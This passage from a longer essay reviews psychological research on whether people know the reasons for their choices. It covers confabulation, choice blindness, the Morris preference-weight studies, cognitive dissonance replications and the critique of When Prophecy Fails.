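In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

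People also made the opposite mistake of reporting influences that had no effect. Eugene Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky told students how one randomly chosen participant had behaved in an experiment and asked them to guess how participants had behaved on average. The single case had a huge anchoring effect on some estimates and none on others, but students in every condition said they had relied on it moderately.

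Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who spoke with a European accent and acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who had seen the cold version insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, but in fact his coldness had made them dislike the traits.

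### The theory that people guess their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by unknowingly working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by looking inward. Most people believe that knit quality affects how much someone likes a pair of stockings, and few believe that the pair's position on a table does, so shoppers mention the knit. On this theory, people's explanations are often correct because common beliefs about causes are often correct, but even a correct explanation is a lucky guess, made without any view of what went on in the mind.

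The theory predicts that outsiders will explain a choice about as well as the person who made it. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present, but their participants persistently denied that the other witnesses had affected them. The researchers then described the experiments to outsiders, who also thought that other people's presence would make no difference.

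Wilson and Dunn (2004) later extended the idea in *Self-Knowledge*. They describe much of the mind as closed to introspection because of how it is built, whereas Freud thought that people push painful material out of awareness. Wilson and Dunn mention experiments in which joggers gave steeper estimates of a hill's slope after a long run than before it, yet could still tilt a board by hand to match the true slope. The joggers had no motive to hide the slope from themselves. Their estimates were wrong because the process that produced them was separate from the one that guided their hands.

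Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. They added that this attempt to bias the results had mostly failed, since most of the features they expected to matter did not, and many they expected to be irrelevant did matter. The experimenters therefore seem as fallible as their participants, but their experiments, like those on biases, still do not show how often people go wrong in everyday life.

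### Objections to the stocking experiment

In 1978 Smith and Miller replied that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their thesis in a form that no evidence could refute, because wrong explanations counted as failures of introspection and right ones as theories that happened to fit. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that they defined causes in a way that made it impossible for participants to know them.

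The halo experiment illustrates this last complaint. The experimenters knew that warmth had improved the ratings of the accent because they could compare two groups. Each student saw only one version of the teacher, and would have had to imagine the other accurately to know how much the warmth had mattered. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, mocked the reasoning that because people fail to name what the experimenter varied, they don't understand their own behaviour.

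Smith and Miller argued that several of the studies had used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed one by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own mental processes. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, thought that comparing participants' explanations with those of outsiders could not settle whether people have this access, because agreement between the two could have more than one explanation. For example, a woman who stops going to a restaurant after it gives her food poisoning knows why she stopped, and a neighbour who heard the story could guess the reason. Their agreement doesn't show that she was guessing too.

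*Telling Just What We Know*, published in the journal *Philosophy* in December 2025, makes a more basic criticism of how people have read the stocking experiment. It distinguishes a decision process from the psychological causes of that process. Introspection, if it works, should reveal the process, whereas the sceptics test whether people can name its causes. The paper also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or remembering it later.

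A shopper might feel the four pairs in turn, have the impression that the last is a little softer, and choose it for that reason. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people put off choosing while they "shop around", which favours whatever they see last. If that habit made the last pair seem softer, the shopper is right about why she chose it and wrong only about why it seemed softer. The experiment can't distinguish her from a shopper who picked the last pair out of habit and invented the softness when the interviewer asked. The second shopper fits the rationaliser picture, but the first acted on a reason, though a bad one.

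### What split-brain patients showed

The psychologist Michael Gazzaniga studied people who explained actions whose causes they could not have known. Surgeons had cut their corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. These "split-brain" patients usually manage well in daily life because they can move their eyes to give both halves the same information. Experimenters can prevent this by flashing pictures for a fraction of a second while the patient stares at a central point. A picture to the right of the point then reaches only the left half of the brain, which usually controls speech and the right hand, while a picture to the left reaches only the right half, which controls the left hand.

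Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described their best-known case, a teenager known as P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere at the same time. Then they laid out a set of cards, which he could look at freely, and asked him to point to those that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which matched the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow.

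Then the experimenters asked P.S. why he had chosen the chicken and the shovel. The half of his brain that controlled speech had seen the claw and could see the shovel card, but it had not seen the snow. P.S. answered without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In similar tests, when the experimenters flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, the patient stood up and explained that he was going to get a Coke.

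Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constantly produces explanations for what the person does. The case of P.S. shows that someone can fluently explain his own action without any access to its cause and without feeling that he is guessing. Cushman and others cite such findings in support of broader claims about human thought.

Such cases are harder to apply to other people. There have been few split-brain patients, they had suffered from epilepsy for years, and surgery had cut the normal route for the missing information. An ordinary person who picks a shovel because of the snow can usually say so. The experiment does not show whether the interpreter, if it exists, ignores information about causes when that information is available. Even P.S. correctly explained why he chose the chicken, the only one of his two choices whose cause he could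 report.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) also point out, in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, that confabulation is harder to detect in healthy people than in patients. Patients' stories often clash so badly with the facts that anyone can see they are false. If healthy people confabulate, their stories are probably plausible, and there is no agreed example of a genuine introspective report to compare them with.

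### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues had already found a way to collect both kinds of explanation from the same people. In an experiment published in 2005, they showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On a few of these, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

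Participants pointed out only 13% of the swaps at the time. The total was no more than 26% even with swaps that came to light in interviews afterwards. In the other cases, people explained why they preferred a face they had turned down a few seconds earlier. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Johansson and colleagues later repeated the procedure with 80 people, who each saw 15 pairs and had four seconds to make each choice. This time participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. One participant said that a swapped face looked kind and resembled a good friend, and another praised a swapped face for its soft cheeks and generous nose. The researchers compared 163 explanations of swapped faces with 228 explanations of faces that people had actually chosen. They counted different types of words and used a computer method that measures how similar texts are in meaning, and found very few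 differences.

This could mean that people made up the true explanations in the same way as the false ones, but the comparison can't establish that, because people holding a photograph tend to describe it whether or not they chose it. "Nice eyes" may be the real reason in one case and an invention in another, and analysing the words won't show which. The swapped trials do show that people can give convincing reasons for a choice they did not make, at least if they believe they made it.

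### Whether participants noticed the swap

Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubted that participants sincerely believed it. In most earlier experiments, nobody had asked participants to report errors, and reporting one would have meant interrupting the task and suggesting that the experimenter had made a mistake or was playing a trick. So Grassi and colleagues ran two computer experiments with 64 people in all. Each participant chose between two pictures 30 times, and on eight occasions the computer displayed the wrong picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation. A camera measured the participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs.

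In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. When they looked through the pairs later, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and wrongly picked less than one pair each on average. Ten of the 41 participants had reported nothing during the task, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One had reacted to an early swap with "Huh? I did not choose that", and had then explained the choice anyway.

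Eight of these ten said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. They knew it wasn't the picture they had chosen, so they were not confabulating. An experimenter who counted only spoken objections would have classed them as choice-blind.

The participants' pupils were wider on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not they reported the swap. In the first experiment, pupils did not reliably widen for swaps that participants failed to identify even afterwards, but there were only 16 usable measurements of these. In the second experiment, which used black-and-white faces like those in the original study, pupils widened even for swaps that participants never identified. Grassi and colleagues think that the participants had noticed. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues, who had found a similar pattern in 2023, thought instead that the pupils reflected mental effort in people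 who were unaware of the swap. A wider pupil shows that the mismatch affected the person, but not that the person was conscious of it.

The memory test is more convincing for the photographs than for the faces. In the second experiment, which used faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They may have missed most of the others, or noticed them and then forgotten which unfamiliar face was which. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed about 65% of the unreported swaps across both experiments. They accept that the results may not fully apply to sleight-of-hand experiments, where participants see what looks like their chosen card arrive in the experimenter's hand.

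Participants' opinion of the experimenter also affects whether they report a swap. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, gave 77 students a computer version with 15 pairs of faces and three swaps. For each choice, participants clicked on a feature such as "Eyes" or "Nose" to justify it, or clicked "I chose the other card". Between the first and second swaps, some saw a fake error message, and an actor came to fix the problem. He either seemed confident or admitted that he lacked the skills. At the second swap, 44% of those who had heard him admit this clicked "I chose the other card", compared with 11% of those who had seen him act confidently and 13% of those who had seen no error message.

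By the third swap the difference was no longer reliable. It faded just as quickly in a second experiment, in which the actor posed as a fellow participant and criticised or praised the laboratory in the waiting room. A third experiment, with 442 people online, used only a welcome message that presented the researchers as experienced or inexperienced. The message had a small effect on the first swap and none afterwards.

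Marchant and colleagues suggest that people initially assume experimenters don't make mistakes, and so blame themselves when something looks wrong. They may also need more evidence before they complain. In the second and third experiments, participants who expected incompetence were slightly more likely to report a swap that hadn't happened, which suggests that some of the effect came from a greater readiness to object. Even when the hint of incompetence had its largest effect, more than half of the swaps went unreported.

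### Whether people mistake their choice or change it

Philosophers disagree about what happens when someone accepts the swapped photograph. On one interpretation, she still prefers the first face but believes she prefers the second, so she gives reasons for a preference she doesn't have. On the other, her false belief that she chose the second face leads her to prefer it, and her reasons describe what she now likes about it. Dominic Lopes has defended a reading of this second kind.

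When participants say "I chose her because", they seem to think the face was their choice all along, which suggests that they are at least mistaken about the past. But they could say this whether or not they now prefer that face. Later behaviour is better evidence that their preference really changed. In follow-up work from 2008, participants who chose again between the same two faces tended to pick the one they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred.

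Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the method on moral opinions in 2012. People marked how far they agreed with statements on a questionnaire, and a trick then reversed the meaning of two statements without changing the marks. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme mark on the scale. Politically active participants, however, were more likely to catch reversals on topical issues. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps.

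In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their political opinions and asked some of them only to acknowledge it and others to justify it. Both groups' opinions shifted towards the false feedback and were still shifted a week later, but those who had given reasons shifted much more. If these people had changed their minds, the order claim is true of their new opinions, because they accepted the opinions before giving reasons for them. But the cause claim is at least partly false, because giving reasons strengthened the opinions, even though a trick had prompted those reasons.

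### Comparing reported reasons with a hundred choices

In all the experiments so far, researchers introduced a cause that people were unlikely to suspect and checked whether they missed it. Morris and colleagues tested whether people know how the things they do consider influence their choices. In five studies with a total of 1,144 participants, they recorded a long series of choices, worked out mathematically what had determined them, and compared the result with people's own accounts of how they had chosen.

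In the first two studies, each participant chose 100 times between two imaginary homes for rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they chose, but did not say they would have to describe it later. A third study used real films, described by attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they picked.

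The basic model assumes that people give each attribute a weight and add up the results:

value of a home = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where x₁ is how well the home scores on the first attribute and w₁ is how much the person cares about it. Suppose homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet. A home of 2,000 square feet then scores 0.5 for size, and one of 1,600 scores 0.3. If the larger home's kitchen scores 0.2 and the smaller home's scores 1, someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2 values the larger home at 0.415 and the smaller at 0.425. She will narrowly prefer the smaller one.

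But people often simplify. They may go by a single attribute, weigh all the attributes they care about equally, or note which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. A person who looked only at size would have taken the larger home. With enough choices, a computer can therefore estimate both a person's weights and their method. Morris and colleagues checked their procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they already knew. They found that only 40% of participants had used the full calculation, which earlier researchers had assumed everyone used. The older studies had therefore probably marked some accurate reports as wrong.

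After the 100 choices, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said which of the simplified methods they had used. For each person, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine estimated from the choices. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Choices | Average correlation | Same, leaving out people who used one attribute | Reported the whole method correctly |
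|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same 100 choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, new choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

The third column matters because about half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report ("I went by size"). But the other participants did almost as well. Someone who picked a method at random would have been right about one time in six, so people also knew something about their methods, although most did not get every part right.

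Accurate reports need not come from introspection. People might have drawn conclusions from their own past choices, or assumed that they cared about what most people care about. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each new participant all the choices one original participant had made, and paid them according to how accurately they identified that person's weights and method. These observers had the same external evidence as the original participants and more incentive to use it.

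The observers did fairly well, but worse than the people who had made the choices. Their average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, or about 0.63 and 0.32. The original participants' reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights for homes, and five times as much for films. This contradicts the idea that people can explain their choices no better than an informed outsider could.

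The observers' success also shows that people could infer some of the answer. The rest might come from private knowledge other than introspection, such as remembering that they have always hated small flats. Though they don't claim to have ruled that out, Morris and colleagues think inference and such knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race or other demographic respects. One test they propose is to alter people's choices in a subtle way that those people couldn't predict, and see whether they can report the change.

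Morris and colleagues also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure. Senior academics were the least accurate, with an average of 0.32. On average, the scientists predicted that 36% of participants would identify their whole method, which was almost exactly right. So the scientists underestimated how well people know what matters to them, but not how well people know the way they combine those factors.

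Individuals' accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance. The researchers collected many measures, including questionnaires on which people rated their own insight, but none reliably predicted who would be accurate. People's confidence in their self-knowledge is therefore poor evidence that it is accurate.

The task suited introspection in some ways. Real homes don't come with a table of nine attributes, and people may find it harder to notice influences that nobody lists. They may also be less accurate, or less honest, when they would be ashamed of the real reason for a choice, such as preferring one job applicant to another because of race. Because the computer placed the two homes in random order, a general preference for the home on one side could not have shown up as a weight. Nisbett and Wilson's result and that of Morris and colleagues can both be correct, since the same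 person might know precisely how much she cared about kitchens and not know that she favoured the home on the right.

### The timing of decisions

Some people think a different kind of experiment supports the order claim. In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face, and to report where the spot was when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a movement. It began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before. Many readers concluded that the brain decides first and the conscious decision merely follows.

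Later work has weakened that conclusion. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed that the build-up could come from random fluctuations in brain activity. If people move when these fluctuations cross a threshold, averaging many recordings aligned to the movement will produce a steady rise, even though no decision took place when the rise began. People's reports of when they decided are also unreliable. William Banks and Eve Isham found in 2009 that people reported deciding later when there was a longer delay between their action and a beep that followed it, so they must have been partly inferring the time from what happened next.

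Even if Libet's timings were right, we could learn little about reasons from them, because his participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with decisions about which of two charities should receive a real donation. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or nearly absent before the decisions that mattered.

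### Why a wrong explanation does not mean there was no reason

People can be wrong about their reasons and still have had reasons. P.S. is the clearest example. He gave a false explanation for pointing to the shovel with his left hand, but he had not pointed at random. Part of his brain had seen snow, and a shovel is useful for clearing it.

Maier's participants made a different mistake. They didn't know where the idea of the pendulum had come from, but they knew why it would work, and they would have dropped the idea if the cord had been too stiff to swing. They were like a mathematician who guesses a theorem and then proves it.

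The pairs in the stocking experiment were identical, so no shopper could have had a sound reason to think one of them better. The interviewer still asked for a choice, so something else had to settle it. Dahl and Waltzer expect rationalisation to be most common in close calls like this.

Nisbett and Wilson could have tested what shoppers do when the options differ by putting a pair of stockings with a visible hole at the right-hand end of the table. If shoppers had still chosen that pair and praised its quality, they would have been ignoring the evidence as well as wrong about the cause of their choice. If they had rejected it, they would have been responding to quality, even though most of them couldn't have said why they preferred that end when the pairs were identical.

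## Experiments on whether beliefs shift to fit past actions

A shopper who praises the knit of her stockings may have invented a reason for choosing them without changing her opinion of anything. Some psychologists think people often go further and adopt beliefs that make sense of what they have already done. If so, the order claim is true of those beliefs, because they form after the actions they seem to justify.

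### Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance

In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people find holding conflicting thoughts unpleasant. He called this state cognitive dissonance and argued that people try to escape it. A smoker who knows that smoking is dangerous could quit or decide that the evidence is weak. Someone who has already acted can't undo the action, so changing a belief may be the only way to resolve the conflict.

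Festinger thought that only some mismatches cause dissonance. Fritz Heider had earlier suggested that people want all their attitudes to agree, so that someone whose spouse loves guacamole should come to like it too. Festinger joked, "I like chicken, chickens like chicken food, and I don't like chicken food." As Cushman reads him, dissonance arises when people act in a way that doesn't make sense given their own beliefs and desires.

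Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith tested the theory in 1959. They gave students an hour of dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Festinger expected the students who got $1 to end up liking the tasks more. He reasoned that $1, unlike $20, was too little to justify even a small lie, so those students could make sense of what they had said only by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad. They rated the tasks 1.40 points higher on an 11-point scale than the students who got $20. Psychologists call this design *induced compliance* because the experimenter induces people to act against their own opinion.

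Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that these students need not have felt any conflict or changed their minds. In his view, people work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would. An onlooker who hears a man call a task fun, with only a dollar to gain by saying so, would conclude that he probably means it. Cushman thinks Bem was right that people often infer the causes of their behaviour, but he rejects Bem's account of dissonance. He cites evidence that dissonance is unpleasant and that people's later choices change, as well as their reports.

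In the other main design, *free choice*, people rate a set of goods, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Jack Brehm introduced it in 1956 with household goods. After choosing, people tended to raise their rating of the item they had picked and lower their rating of the one they had turned down. According to Festinger's theory, a person who has picked a toaster over an equally attractive radio feels uneasy about the radio's good points and plays them down.

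### How free choice can imitate a change of mind

Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings measure preferences imprecisely and choices provide more information about them.

Suppose Ann's liking for the toaster is always 6 on an 8-point scale and her liking for the radio is always 4. Each time she rates something, her answer is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, so she rates the toaster 5 or 7 and the radio 3 or 5. The experimenter offers her a choice between them only if she rated them equally, which means she gave both a 5. She takes the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, the toaster will get 6 on average and the radio 4. A 2-point gap has opened in the toaster's favour, as Festinger would predict, but her liking for both has not changed.

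Her neighbour Ben has the opposite tastes and takes the radio. His ratings also move apart by an average of 2 points in favour of the item he took. The two results don't cancel out, because researchers measure the gap between the chosen item and the rejected one, whichever item each person took.

One remedy is to have some people rate the goods twice before they choose. Ann's second ratings will still average 6 and 4, and she will still take the toaster, so the gap will appear even though her choice came too late to affect her ratings. When Chen and Risen had people choose last, the ratings still moved apart. To show that choosing changes preferences, an experiment would have to find a larger gap among people who choose between the two ratings.

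Chen had earlier made a similar objection to research on monkeys by Louisa Egan and colleagues. They found three colours of sweet that a monkey seemed to like equally, and let it choose between two of them. The monkey then tended to prefer the third colour to the one it had rejected, as if it had turned against that colour. But suppose a monkey has a slight, fixed order of preference and picks red over blue. Three orders are then possible:

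- red, blue, green
- red, green, blue
- green, red, blue

Green ranks above blue in two of the three orders. If all the orders were equally likely initially, the monkey should choose green over blue two-thirds of the time even if its preferences never changed. The same problem affects Cushman's evidence about later choices, since people with stable tastes will keep choosing what they chose before.

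Researchers can rule out the possibility that existing preferences determined a choice by tricking people into believing they made one when they didn't. In 2010 Tali Sharot and colleagues did this with a supposedly subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it slightly more. In some choice-blindness experiments, people also later favoured the face they had been tricked into defending.

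In 2021 Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined the results of free-choice experiments that had guarded against the artefact and still found an effect, with a *d* of about 0.4. Choosing something therefore does seem to make people like it more, though Brehm's original method could not have shown this.

### The large replication of induced compliance

After early studies like Festinger and Carlsmith's, which varied payment, researchers began to vary how free people felt to refuse. In the usual version, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Some are told that writing it is entirely up to them, while others are simply told to start. Students who agreed to write the essay can't blame the experimenter for it, so they should feel more dissonance than those given no choice and move further towards the position they argued for.

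Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They modelled their experiment on one that Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper published in 1983, in which students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus. The 1983 experiment had only ten people in each group and reported a very large effect (*d* = 2.40). Vaidis and colleagues recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries and fixed their main analyses in advance. The main comparison included 3,822 students, after exclusions such as people who had guessed the purpose of the study or would not be at the same university the following year.

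Most of the laboratories told students that a university committee was considering a large rise in tuition fees, and that it had enough arguments against the rise but wanted arguments in favour. Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. The experimenter first told some of them that taking part was voluntary, and they agreed aloud and signed a form. The experimenter simply told others to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for future committees to look into. In nearly all the laboratories, students had given their opinion of the fee rise at least a week earlier.

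| Average score | Essay for the policy, free to refuse | Essay for the policy, told to write | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
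| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who heard that they could refuse felt freer, but this had no effect on their opinions. The difference in support between the first two groups was tiny and in the opposite direction to the one predicted (*d* = −0.03). The results did not vary significantly between laboratories. Leaving out students who had ignored the essay instructions, as earlier researchers usually did, made no difference. Vaidis and colleagues kept these students in their main analysis because people with the strongest opinions are the most likely to defy the instructions and the least likely to change their minds. Removing them can therefore create an apparent effect.

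Students who argued for the policy became more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else (*d* = 0.26). The difference was about half a point on the nine-point scale, and the students who argued for the policy still firmly opposed it on average. The comparison group's average had also risen by almost half a point since the earlier survey. Most students had started near the bottom of the scale, where chance variation in their answers would tend to raise the average.

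Sleegers said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the effect of writing the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. The effect fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency alone is enough to cause dissonance, and essay writers felt more uncomfortable and conflicted. But those who felt worst were the least favourable to the policy, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort had changed their minds. This is hard to interpret because students reported their feelings after giving their opinions, and a change of opinion might already have relieved the discomfort.

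Vaidis and colleagues also discuss a simpler explanation, that the students persuaded themselves. A student asked for three arguments for higher fees may find one that is better than expected. That would be reasoning, even though an experimenter chose which side to argue. The cause claim would then be false of the change in opinion, since the arguments produced it. If dissonance was responsible, the arguments mattered only because the student was uncomfortable about having written them. Varying the students' freedom to refuse was meant to separate these explanations, because an argument is equally good whether or not its author could have declined to write it.

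### Objections and the organisers' reply

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students in the group without a choice had not felt forced. Their average rating of how free they felt was 4.44, close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. They may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too, which would explain why both groups shifted equally. Pauer and colleagues suggested that students now constantly give consent, even to browser cookies, and assume they can refuse. When they reanalysed the data, they found that students who felt freer had become more favourable to the policy after arguing for it.

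Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied on behalf of the replication project in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier studies in which people given no choice had felt even freer than their counterparts in the replication, and the researchers had still taken the results as support for the theory. They also pointed out that Pauer and colleagues had found only a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be harder to persuade, without one causing the other.

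Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that students might have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, that the essays might have been too long, and that a short task beforehand might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answered that if students had blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, the difference between essay writers and the neutral group should have disappeared as well. They added that if a brief task could prevent dissonance, people would rarely feel it in ordinary life, because they have nearly always just been doing something else.

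The objection about choice is the most serious because it could be true, and if it is, dissonance remains a possible cause of the shift. But that would not make dissonance more likely than self-persuasion, because both would then predict the same result in the two groups.

Sleegers and colleagues were also worried about the earlier evidence. They identified 104 previous studies that had used essays and varied people's freedom to refuse. None was preregistered, and the median group size was 13.5 people. With 14 people in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is at least about 0.78. If journals mostly publish significant results, published studies of this size will make even a small effect look large. One review of published experiments found an average *d* of 0.81, though another found 0.51.

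Sleegers and colleagues tested only one of the methods used to study dissonance theory, so they did not claim to have refuted it. The preprint *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* adds evidence from outside the laboratory that military conscripts do not come to justify their service, and that harsher initiation rituals in student fraternities do not predict greater solidarity. The evidence on conscripts is a weak test of the version of the theory that depends on choice, because conscripts can say that the law required them to serve.

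### The group that expected a flood

The best-known account of people keeping a belief despite contrary evidence is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When neither came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now sought it, because winning converts would help them keep believing.

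The independent scholar Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared this account with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with magazines of the time. He found that the group had been looking for converts for months before the flood was due. *When Prophecy Fails* reported that apparently none of the more than fifty people who received an early announcement had published it, but Kelly found it in a flying-saucer magazine from September 1954. The book also treated similar events differently depending on their date. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book did not count this as a serious attempt to recruit him. On 18 December, after a first rescue had failed to happen, Martin spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book used the visit to illustrate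 her recruiting technique.

The researchers had also posed as believers, and they influenced the events they were studying. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night of the expected rescue, he criticised her first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of her leading followers, went after him. Riecken said he was struggling to believe and asked for help. Laughead told him, "I've cut every bridge", and then, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened, and only then wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

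Laughead's words fit Festinger's theory well, since he had already lost his job over his beliefs. But he was answering a plea for reassurance from a man he thought had special standing, so we can't know what he would have said to a neutral listener.

Kelly accepts that the group kept its belief for a few days, but it soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she had not really expected a physical rescue. She went on to teach for decades under another name, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 volumes of her teachings. *When Prophecy Fails* had blamed legal trouble for the group's collapse. Martin had fled because she was threatened with being sent to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads faced a court case over their sanity and their children. These pressures could explain why the followers scattered, but not why Martin never taught the prophecy to her later followers,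 who believed she had psychic powers.

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas called Kelly's focus on recruitment narrow and thought he should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Gulyas agreed that the study had ethical problems but did not think its flaws undermined cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly suggested. On UFOs, Kelly answers that the three already believed in them before the prophecy, as did many people in their circle. He adds that Festinger and his colleagues counted only belief in the specific prediction that failed, since they did not expect disappointed members of a Christian sect to give up Christianity.

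Martin and Laughead may still have rationalised, but not in the way the book describes. Laughead later suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Martin's remark to the editor is hard to reconcile with her repeatedly sending her followers outside that night to meet the saucers. Both gave up the prediction but seem to have reinterpreted it in a way that made the mistake look smaller. The failure did change what they believed about the flood, which counts against the insensitivity claim.

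Other groups have also been discouraged by failed prophecies. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group in 1962, a Baha'i group in 1983 and the Jehovah's Witnesses, none of which found the surge in recruiting that Festinger would have predicted. Some scholars of religion have argued that such movements usually survive. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that vanish.

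### Cushman's case for rationalising

Cushman accepts that people adjust their beliefs and desires to fit their actions, and asks why evolution would have produced this habit. He imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and goes to the living room. If this person then concluded that the cookies must be in the living room, they would be adding a false belief to a mistaken action. Revising a belief to fit an action makes sense only if the action contains information that the belief lacked.

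His explanation has five steps:

1. Reasoning is only one source of behaviour. People also act from instinct, habit and social norms, which can guide them without any weighing of beliefs and desires.
2. Natural selection shaped our instincts, reward shaped our habits, and cultural evolution shaped our norms. The actions they produce therefore tend to be useful, and contain information about what is dangerous or worth having.
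3. That information takes the form "do this". To plan, people need it in the form "this is true" or "this is worth wanting".
4. After acting, a person works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, as though she had planned it.
5. She adopts those beliefs and desires and uses them in later plans.

Cushman gives the example of women in Fiji who avoid certain seafood while pregnant or nursing because of a taboo. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, though the women don't know exactly why they are harmful. A mother who notices that she avoids these fish may conclude that they are dangerous. She can then work out that she shouldn't give them to her baby or to sick people, which the taboo did not tell her. Her explanation of her own behaviour, which Cushman calls a "useful fiction", is wrong because she was following a custom, but her belief about the fish is right.

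Many beliefs could explain the same action. Someone who recoils from a snake might conclude that snakes bite, or that they shoot crossbows. Cushman thinks people choose between explanations roughly as Bayes' rule recommends:

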